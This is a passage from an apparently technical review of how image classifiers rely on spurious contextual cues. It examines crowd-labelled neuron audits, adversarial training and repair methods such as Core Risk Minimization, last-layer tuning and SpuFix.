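The figure of 357 probably overstates the number of classes where context alone can trigger the label. If the rate of overlap is the same, only about 130 of the Tübingen group's 233 classes also have a crowd-labelled feature, so the stricter search found nothing for some 230 crowd-labelled classes. Some of those classes must have harmful cues that a quick search missed, but the cues in others probably have little effect on their own. For the bullet train, noise on the spurious region changed the prediction for just one photograph in 65.

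The count of 630 spurious pairs needs a different correction because it includes duplicates. When three neurons for the class groom respond to the same cue, they add three to the total, so the workers found fewer than 630 distinct cues. Nobody has published a count with the duplicates merged.

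## Do labels taken from one network hold for other networks and datasets?

All 5,000 labels describe neurons in a single robust ResNet-50. The Tübingen audit traced some of the missing cues to the choice of five neurons per class, but the network itself may be another source of gaps, because workers had no neuron to judge for a cue it never learned. The labels can also include cues that this network relies on but other classifiers don't use.

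Wang and colleagues acknowledge that labels taken from one network may not hold for others, but argue that the cues a classifier learns depend more on the data than on the model. For example, whether water predicts "otter" depends on the photographs, and any network trained on them can learn this cue. Wang and colleagues expect nearly all networks to rely on the most predictive cues, though networks may weigh cues differently. They concede that their network could miss a pattern that other networks use, but think such patterns are mainly the meaningless ones that adversarial training removes, which an audit of visible cues can leave out.

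Part of the evidence is that spurious gaps correlate across models, though some of that correlation comes from testing every model on the same photographs. The rest of the evidence comes from an experiment that damages parts of images.

### Do two networks use a region in the same way?

Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with DeiT-Small, a transformer of about the same size. For each of the 5,000 class-feature pairs, they took the 65 photographs that most activated the feature's neuron. They then altered the region under the neuron's mask by greying it out, blurring it or rotating patches of it. The drop in accuracy measures how much a network depends on the region's colour, texture or shape.

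The paper reports a correlation of 0.724 between the drops in the two networks but, as with the spurious gaps, calls this number both r and r². If it is r, one network's drops account for about 52% of the variation in the other's.

The results differed most between networks when the patches were rotated. DeiT-Small often lost almost no accuracy where ResNet-50 lost a good deal, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that transformers are unusually robust to rotated, shuffled or missing patches. So even if two networks use the same books to classify a photograph of a bookcase, only one of them may rely on the books' outlines.

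The correlation supports the reply less than it seems to. Most of the pairs are core, so the correlation mainly shows that the two networks depend on the same parts of objects. Both networks were also tested on images damaged within the same masks, and a mask that covers most of the image will hurt any network's performance, whatever cues it uses. A correlation calculated only for the spurious pairs, with masks of similar size, would be a better test.

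### Why agreement does not make the list complete

Even a perfect correlation would concern only the cues in the crowd labels. Suppose that ResNet-50 and DeiT-Small both recognise hummingbirds partly by the feeder, which the labels omit. No mask would cover the feeder, so it would stay undamaged, and the correlation would be the same however much the networks depend on it.

Two networks' accuracy drops can be highly correlated even if the networks don't depend equally on the same regions. If damaging three regions lowers one network's accuracy by 4, 10 and 30 points and another's by 2, 5 and 15, the correlation is exactly 1, although the second network depends on each region half as much.

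To test for completeness, researchers would have to repeat the labelling with a second network and count the new cues. The Tübingen audit came closest by using a different robust ResNet-50, but it also changed the method and the annotators, so its extra cues can't be attributed to the network alone. *SpurLens* takes its candidate cues from GPT-4, so it may also miss cues that another model would find. In a smaller check, its researchers asked two other language models for cues for the 15 Hard ImageNet classes. About half of the suggestions (52% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 49% from Qwen 2.5) closely matched one of GPT-4's. The rest included looser matches as well as new ideas.

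CLIP provides some of the best evidence that training data matter. In the comparison of 89 models, the zero-shot CLIP models, which learned from captioned web pictures, had the pattern of spurious gaps least like that of the other models. Much of their lead on photographs without the spurious cues disappeared when researchers fitted a new last layer to CLIP on ImageNet's labels. The rest of the network stayed the same, so the change must have come from the new layer and the data it learned from. This supports the reply, but it also narrows what the labels describe to the cues that ImageNet teaches.

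### What adversarial training does to the cues

Adversarial training can itself make a network rely more on spurious features. This is surprising, because many researchers had blamed the weakness of classifiers to deliberate attacks on their use of spurious correlations, so training against attacks might seem likely to reduce such use. In their 2022 study of the question, Moayeri and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model that predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. If an attacker may change the features by at most ε, then

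largest error under attack = error without attack + ε × size of the weights

How to measure the size of the weights depends on how the limit is defined. In an invented example, the right answer is 2c for a core feature c, and a spurious feature s always equals c in the training data. A weight of 2 on c alone predicts the training data perfectly, and so does a weight of 1 on each feature.

| What the attacker's limit applies to | Size of the weights | Core only | Both features |
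|---|---|---|---|
| Total change (l1) | Largest weight | 2 | 1 |
| Root of the summed squares (l2) | Root of the summed squares | 2 | 1.41 |
| Largest single change (l∞) | Sum of the weights | 2 | 2 |

With an l1 or l2 limit, the model that also uses the spurious feature is harder to attack because the attacker has to divide a fixed budget between two features. An l∞ limit lets the attacker change every feature by the full amount, so a second feature doesn't help unless it has larger values. For example, if s were always 3c, a weight of 2/3 on s alone would give the right answer, and the size of the weights would fall from 2 to 2/3. Using a large spurious feature therefore helps under any of the three limits.

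In this example the spurious feature is as informative as the core one, so relying on it doesn't reduce accuracy until the correlation breaks. Moayeri and colleagues' model allows the correlation to be imperfect, in which case adversarial training makes the classifier more resistant to attack but increases its ordinary error. They calculated the best weights for a case with two core and three spurious features. With l1 and l2 limits, the share of the squared weights on spurious features grew as the limit rose. When they changed the relation between the two kinds of feature, models that used all five lost more accuracy than models that used only the core ones. The theory assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs, which Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge often isn't true of images, since colour, for example, can be a spurious feature of the object itself.

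They then compared 20 robust networks with ordinary versions. The robust networks were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, with each architecture trained under five l2 limits and five l∞ limits. Two tests put objects on new backgrounds. ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and measures how much lower accuracy is when the new background comes from a random class than when it comes from the object's own class. Waterbirds consists of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds.

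| Networks with a larger background effect than the ordinary version | l2 training | l∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Random backgrounds reduced the ImageNet-9 accuracy of the ResNet-50 with the largest l2 limit by 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The l∞ results are close to what chance would produce, which is consistent with the theory.

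Moayeri and colleagues also used ObjectNet, a collection of household objects that people photographed in their own homes at unusual angles. Robust networks lost a larger share of their ImageNet accuracy there than ordinary networks did. On ImageNet photographs with added noise or blur, which affect object and background alike, all networks lost about the same share. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that spurious features explain the difference. ObjectNet is weaker evidence than the pasted backgrounds, because an unusual angle also changes how the object looks.

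#### What this means for the audit

The Maryland network had l2 training with a limit of 3, so it belongs to the group in which the effect is clearest. That makes it a good place to look for spurious features, as Wang and colleagues argue, but a search there can still miss some. Adversarial training discourages the use of any cue that a small change to the image can erase, including some that people can see. Suppose a faint watermark covers 2,000 pixels and brightens each of their 6,000 colour values by 0.03, or about eight of the 256 levels on a screen. Its l2 norm is 0.03 × √6,000, or about 2.3, which is below the limit of 3, so the alterations made during training could remove it completely. An ordinary network could still learn to use the watermark. Wang and colleagues' claim that the overlooked patterns are mainly meaningless is therefore plausible, but there are exceptions that matter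 in practice.

### New datasets without new adversarial training

Adversarial training is expensive and needs a lot of data, so the method would have few uses if every dataset needed its own robust network. Wang and colleagues avoid this by keeping the ImageNet network fixed and training only a new last layer for the new classes. This takes minutes. They then rank the existing neurons by importance for each new class, and a person judges them as before. They tried it on three datasets:

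| Task | Accuracy | Spurious cues found |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: land bird or water bird | 77.6% | Land and water backgrounds |
| Celeb-A (celebrity photographs): blond or brown hair | 95.3% | Faces and skin colour |
| UTKFace (face photographs): gender | 86.5% | Suit and tie for men, pink for women |
| UTKFace: race, five classes | 66.7% | Glasses for the class "Indian" |

The method succeeded most clearly on Waterbirds, where it found that the background was a spurious cue, as the dataset's designers had intended. Accuracy is low partly because the designers removed the link between birds and backgrounds in the validation images.

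In Celeb-A, the well-known spurious cue for hair colour is gender, but Wang and colleagues unexpectedly found neurons whose heatmaps fell on people's faces. The most activating photographs for such a neuron all seemed to show people of one race, and the least activating ones showed people of another. They infer that a classifier may link brown skin with brown hair and misjudge blond people with brown skin, but they didn't measure its accuracy for that group. Singla and Feizi had warned that heatmaps may not show signals such as race. Comparing the most and least activating photographs made the signal visible here, but the crowd workers on ImageNet had seen only the most activating ones.

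Although the neurons transferred to these datasets, the crowd labels did not, because a neuron that workers judged spurious for some ImageNet class has to be judged again for a class such as "blond hair". The neurons also detect only patterns that helped with ImageNet. Moayeri and colleagues mention medical classifiers that relied on markers specific to a hospital, and there is little reason to expect a neuron for such a marker in a network trained on ImageNet. The 66.7% accuracy for race calls for similar caution, since a network trained directly on the faces would probably be more accurate and might use other cues.

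### Transformers, one patch at a time

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) looked for spurious signals without a robust network or crowd workers. They used a transformer, ViT-B/16, which splits an image into 196 patches, called tokens. Unlike a convolutional network, which needs a complete image, a transformer can run with some tokens missing. They removed one token at a time and recorded how far the network's confidence in the correct label fell. Greying out a patch instead of removing it could itself disrupt the network's prediction.

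They then compared the tokens inside ImageNet's bounding box for the object with those outside it, using two scores:

- A-TSI is the average influence of the tokens outside the box divided by the average inside.
- M-TSI is the largest influence outside the box divided by the largest inside.

A score above 1 means that the surroundings matter more than the object. In an invented example, the average token lowers confidence by 0.004 inside the box and 0.001 outside, so A-TSI is 0.25. One token over a watermark lowers confidence by 0.06 and the strongest token on the object lowers it by 0.03, so M-TSI is 2 and, unlike A-TSI, reveals the watermark.

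Kang and colleagues tested networks with ordinary and self-supervised training, which doesn't use labels, on ImageNet's validation photographs. They report that the training method substantially affected how much a network relied on non-core signals, even when the architecture was the same. This qualifies the claim that the data matter far more than the training. But in certain classes, many photographs led several networks to rely strongly on such signals, as the Maryland group would expect. Common sources included background artifacts and watermarks, which a robust network may overlook.

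The scores rely on bounding boxes, so they don't directly test the crowd labels. A box around an otter also contains some water, which would count as part of the object. Removing one token at a time probably works better for small cues than for scenery, because if water covers 80 tokens, removing one leaves the other 79. The crowd labels are better suited to scenery because they come from neurons that can respond to a whole stretch of water.

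### Models that answer questions about images

Multimodal language models answer questions about images, and their training data extend far beyond ImageNet. *SpurLens* asked these models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains a hummingbird. In one test, which used the Tübingen photographs of cues without the object, GPT-4o-mini wrongly answered yes for 3.2% of the photographs, compared with 0.3% of random ImageNet photographs. The three other models tested did so for 9.5% to 12.5%, compared with 1.1% to 2.2%. Cues that robust ImageNet networks learned can therefore mislead models with very different training, though fairly rarely.

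To test the crowd labels directly, the researchers used the original ranking of photographs for the 15 classes in Hard ImageNet, which is based on the neurons that workers had labelled spurious. They compared how often a model recognised the object in the 50 highest-ranked and 50 lowest-ranked photographs of each class. The table shows the average gaps in percentage points for this ranking, for the strongest cue that *SpurLens* found, and for the best of 16 random rankings.

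| Model | Crowd-label ranking | Strongest *SpurLens* cue | Best of 16 random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 12.1 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 7.5 | 13.2 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 | 12.6 | 9.1 |

The crowd labels carry information about all four models, although for two of them the crowd-label ranking does no better than the random column. That column is a fair comparison only for *SpurLens*, which also picks the largest of many gaps. The crowd-label ranking was fixed in advance, so it should be compared with a single random ranking, which would have an average gap of zero. The best of 16 random rankings should lie about 1.8 standard deviations above zero, so the random column implies a standard error of roughly one point for each 15-class average. All four crowd-label gaps are at least four times that. As with any spurious gap, harder-to-see objects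 may account for part of these gaps.

*SpurLens* also ranked the 15 classes using a simpler classifier fitted to the part of Qwen2-VL that processes images. This classifier's average gap was 8.2 points, but its gaps for individual classes correlated at only 0.25 with the full model's. Fifteen classes are too few for a precise estimate, but the low correlation suggests that a class's gap in one system is a poor guide to its gap in another, even when both use the same image-processing network.

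Results on the older benchmarks differ. On Waterbirds, Qwen2-VL recognised 94.6% of water birds on water but 81.4% on land, so the background affects it too, unless the errors come from the birds having been pasted onto the backgrounds. On Celeb-A, classifiers trained to recognise blond hair often get fewer than half of the blond men right, because most blond people in the dataset are women. Qwen2-VL, which was not trained on that task, got 96.6% of blond men and 98.3% of blond women right.

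## Can the labels make a classifier rely less on context?

If an audit finds that a classifier recognises otters partly by the water, the obvious next step is to make it rely on the water less. The Maryland group tried to reduce this kind of reliance with the masks in 2022 and with the spuriosity rankings in 2023. The Tübingen group published a method in 2023 that corrects the classifier's class scores without changing the network.

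### Training with noise around the object

Singla and colleagues proposed Core Risk Minimization, which trains a network on images with noise everywhere except on the object:

min over θ of the average of ℓ(f_θ(x + z × (1 − c)), y)

Here f_θ(x) is the class scores that a network with weights θ gives image x, y is the label, c is the merged core mask and z is random noise of strength σ. The average is over the training images and the noise. Pixels where c is 1 stay unchanged, and pixels where c is 0 get the full noise. A network that recognises otters by the river will make mistakes when noise covers the river, so training should push it towards using the animal. For an image with no core mask, setting c to 1 everywhere gives ordinary training.

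Singla and colleagues put noise on everything outside the core mask because they had far more core masks than spurious ones. They tried two ways of approximating the objective, separately and together:

- **Noise.** Each image gets one random draw of noise outside its core mask. Networks overfitted to the noise and did worse on clean images, so the researchers left it out of randomly chosen batches, for example half of them.
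- **Gradient penalty.** The gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. The penalty is the sum of its squared values outside the core mask, ‖(1 − c) × ∇ₓℓ‖², so a network pays for being sensitive to small changes there.

They trained ResNet-50s from scratch and tested them on the held-out part of Salient ImageNet-1M. Core accuracy is accuracy with noise outside the widened core mask, and spurious accuracy is accuracy with noise inside it. The figures are averages over four runs, with the spread between runs:

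| Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.37% ± 0.67 | 52.02% ± 1.95 | 12.12% ± 1.75 | 0.624 |
| Noise | 73.74% ± 0.69 | 59.23% ± 6.36 | 11.49% ± 5.67 | 0.692 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.06% ± 0.11 | 54.37% ± 1.66 | 12.37% ± 2.39 | 0.633 |
| Both | 74.95% ± 0.19 | 63.86% ± 2.92 | 8.97% ± 2.95 | 0.759 |

The combination raised core accuracy by almost 12 points, well beyond the spread across runs. Clean accuracy rose by 0.58 points, less than the spread of the ordinary runs, so this result shows only that the method did not reduce clean accuracy.

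The main weakness is that training and testing use the same kind of noise, placed with masks from the same neurons, so a network may just have adapted to grainy backgrounds. It might also have learned to look for the clean patch when everything except the otter is grainy, which helps in the test but not in a real photograph. The gradient penalty involves no noise, so neither effect can explain its gain, but that gain is only 2.35 points and barely exceeds the spread. The masks can also have gaps. If no core neuron responds to an otter's back, the back gets noise too, and the network learns to classify otters without it.

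Relative core sensitivity (RCS), the gap between core and spurious accuracy as a share of the largest possible gap, is hard to interpret here. The ordinary runs score 0.624, higher than any of the 42 ready-made models that Singla and colleagues tested, the best of which scored 0.574, but these networks are fragile. Noise outside the core region lowered accuracy by 22 points in the ordinary runs and 11 in the best-trained runs, compared with fewer than 8 in a ready-made ResNet-50, which had the advantage of having trained on the test photographs. Singla and colleagues left out data augmentation (random changes to the training images) because they wanted to show that the approach was feasible, not to reach the highest accuracy. It is unknown whether the gain would persist with augmentation.

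### Refitting the last layer on photographs without the cue

The rankings allow a repair that needs much less computation. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that networks already learn features good enough to recognise the unusual photographs, such as otters on land, but that the last layer gives these features too little weight. So they tuned only the last layer and kept the rest of the network fixed, using the 100 training photographs with the lowest spuriosity from each of the 357 classes with a spurious label. These 35,700 photographs make up less than 3% of the training set. Each passes through the network once, and the program stores its activations, so the tuning takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

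They did this for five models, including ResNets and vision transformers with supervised, self-supervised and adversarial training. The spurious gap (accuracy on the highest-spuriosity photographs minus accuracy on the lowest-spuriosity ones) fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, to below 5. Validation accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points.

The figure of 5 is partly built in, because Wang and colleagues stopped tuning as soon as the gap dropped below it. They did so to avoid overfitting to the unusual photographs. The comparison with other ways of choosing 100 photographs per class is more informative:

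- Tuning on random photographs from the same classes did not close the gap.
- Tuning on photographs that the model had misclassified reduced the gap somewhat more than random ones did, but far less than low-spuriosity ones, and validation accuracy dropped substantially.

Wang and colleagues suggest that tuning on misclassified photographs worked badly because models make errors for many reasons, including wrong labels, which then teach the model the wrong thing. Low-spuriosity photographs can even be clearer than typical ones. For example, an unlit lighter is easier to see than one with its flame burning in the dark.

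These baselines show that the choice of photographs matters, but the method uses the same neurons to choose the photographs and to define the gap. The tuning uses training images and the gap uses validation images, so memorisation doesn't explain the result. However, if the neurons miss a cue, as they missed the hummingbird's feeder, neither the tuning nor the test will account for it. Mislabelled neurons could also make the classifier worse. If the water buffalo's "spurious" neuron actually detects brown hide, the tuning would train the last layer on the photographs that show the least of the animal, and the change in the gap would look like an improvement.

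The gap can also shrink because accuracy falls on high-spuriosity photographs. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the otters in water and 70% of those on land. Tuning that brought both to 80% would improve recognition on land, but tuning that left land at 70% and reduced water to 72% would shrink the gap almost as much. In the experiment, the tuned models were much less accurate on high-spuriosity photographs than the randomly tuned ones. Overall accuracy fell so little that accuracy on low-spuriosity photographs probably rose, but the change in the gap combines the two effects.

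The gap was already negative for about 56 of the 357 classes, so an average over all 357 could hide a change for the worse in those classes. For example, models already did better on close-ups of car wheels than on wheels attached to visible cars, and tuning on the close-ups would, if anything, widen that difference.

### Subtracting the cue from the score

SpuFix, the Tübingen method, changes no weights. Neuhaus and colleagues had already split each class score into a constant and the amounts α that the neural PCA components (combinations of neurons) add to it. They had also marked some of these components as spurious. SpuFix removes whatever those components add:

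new score(x) = score(x) − sum of max(α_l(x), 0) over the spurious components l of the class

In an invented example, a photograph of a bee on a feeder scores 9 for "hummingbird" and 7 for "bee", and the feeder component contributes 4 of the 9. SpuFix lowers the hummingbird score to 5, so the classifier predicts "bee". A real hummingbird at the same feeder might score 14, which would fall to 10 and still be the highest score. If the component's α is negative, SpuFix doesn't change it. Each α measures a difference from the class average, so the average effect of feeders remains in the constant part of the score.

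The components belong to one robust ResNet-50, so applying SpuFix to another network takes an extra step. For each spurious component, the method looks for the direction in the second network's own contributions that rises and falls most closely with α over the class's training images. It needs no search to find it:

direction = sum over the images of α(x) × (contributions for x − class average), scaled to length 1

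Photographs with a prominent feeder shift the direction towards the second network's response to feeders. A class can have several such directions, and they may overlap, so a least-squares calculation divides the image's activity among them before the subtraction. This step needs the ImageNet training images, but no new labels or retraining.

The direction may represent more than the feeder. If hummingbirds at feeders usually hover with their wings spread, the second network's response to the wings will also vary with α, and SpuFix may subtract part of the response to the bird itself.

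#### Does SpuFix work?

Neuhaus and colleagues tested it on Spurious ImageNet, their collection of photographs that show a cue without the object. They report the average AUC, which measures how well a classifier separates these photographs from ones that do show the object.

| Model | AUC before | AUC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tübingen robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
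| Maryland robust ResNet-50 | 0.651 | 0.764 | 57.9% | 57.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.851 | 0.860 | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.748 | 0.795 | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| ViT-B/16, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 0.917 | 0.925 | 86.0% | 85.9% |

The gain was large for the network that supplied the components. Its AUC rose in 95 of the 100 classes, and for "bookshop" it rose from 0.332 to 0.932. The network lost a little accuracy, but Neuhaus and colleagues regard part of that loss as a good sign, because some of the new errors are on cropped photographs that no longer show the balance beam or puck.

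In ordinary networks the gain was much smaller. SpuFix moved the ResNet-50 about 6% of the way from its original AUC to a perfect 1, compared with 36% for the Tübingen robust network. Among the other ordinary networks, the largest gain was the ResNet-101's 0.047, and one EfficientNet did not gain at all. The method requires almost no resources, so there is little reason not to use it, but most of the problem remains in the networks that people deploy. It also can't add a feature that a network never learned. If a network doesn't know what a puck looks like, subtracting the rink and the players leaves it with very little to recognise one by.

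The benchmark and the repair share a source, because Neuhaus and colleagues used the same α values to find the test photographs and to correct the scores. They checked this with the 30 photographs of feeders, canals and flags that they had collected without any filter. SpuFix reduced the number that the robust network mislabelled from 21 to seven:

| Class | Mislabelled before | Mislabelled after | Average probability before | Average probability after |
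|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Gondola | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Flagpole | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Of the three methods, only this one was checked on photographs chosen without using its own neurons or components. The check was small and used the network on which SpuFix works best.

### The matchstick and its flame

All of these methods aim to reduce the influence of spurious cues. Singla and colleagues' example of the class "matchstick" shows why that can go wrong. A flame is not part of a matchstick, but it can be so bright that the stick is impossible to make out, and then the flame is the best evidence in the picture. The robust network relied on the flame when most of the stick was outside the frame. Spurious features helped fewer classes than they hurt, but Singla and colleagues still warn against removing them completely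 and recommend looking at each class separately.

They designed their objective to handle this case by becoming ordinary training when the core features are missing or unknown. But in their experiments they used the core masks for every training image, however weakly the image activated the core neurons. A mask always has a peak somewhere, even when no stick is visible, so a photograph showing little more than a flame would usually still get noise on much of the flame.

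Low-spuriosity tuning would favour photographs of unlit matches, which probably makes lit ones harder to recognise. SpuFix would remove the contribution of a flame component, if the auditors had marked one for the class. Whether either change helps depends on the photographs the classifier will be used on. A program that sorts pictures of household goods should probably ignore flames, but a program that looks for fire hazards should take them into account.

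Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, make the same argument about a seagull, which is easier to identify with the sea behind it. In their view it is subjective whether a feature counts as spurious, so a repair should let the user choose how far to reduce its influence. Their method has three steps:

1. Copy the classifier, freeze everything except the last layer, and train the copy to recognise the unwanted cue as if it were a class.
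2. Find the connection that matters most to this invented class, using a score that combines activations and gradients.
3. Replace that single weight in the original classifier with a calculated value that cancels its role in recognising the cue.

They report results that match or beat those of methods that retrain the network. The first step still requires examples of the cue. For ImageNet, these could come from the top of a spuriosity ranking.

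### Newer repairs and tests

Refitting the last layer may not be enough. In *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026), a method that also changes how a convolutional network combines its features before the last layer did better than refitting alone. It also beat a version of refitting that retrained the final convolutional layer too, which gave that version many more weights to adjust. A likely reason is that a ResNet averages each neuron's response over the whole image. If one neuron responds to both fur and water, the average mixes them, and no choice of weight in the last layer can separate them. Training the rest of the network to learn better features helped both methods, so these repairs add to better training rather than replace it.

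*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added patterns unrelated to the class to training images from ImageNet and a smaller dataset. Because they planted the cues themselves, the test doesn't depend on neurons to find them. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced reliance on the patterns only marginally and widened the gap between images with and without them, while a method that edits the model using a small set of cleaned images nearly closed the gap. This is not direct evidence against low-spuriosity tuning, because planted patterns are simpler than rivers and reeds and the fine-tuning was not Wang and colleagues' procedure. But it suggests that planted cues would be a good way to test low-spuriosity tuning, since researchers would know exactly which images contain them.

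The published figures for Core Risk Minimization, low-spuriosity tuning and SpuFix all come from the groups that proposed them. *Corner Cases* describes such repairs as helpful in many cases, but notes that less is known about how they perform when the object's size or position changes. That matters because the contextual cues tend to be strongest when the object is small or off-centre, which is also when a classifier made to ignore context has the least other information to use.
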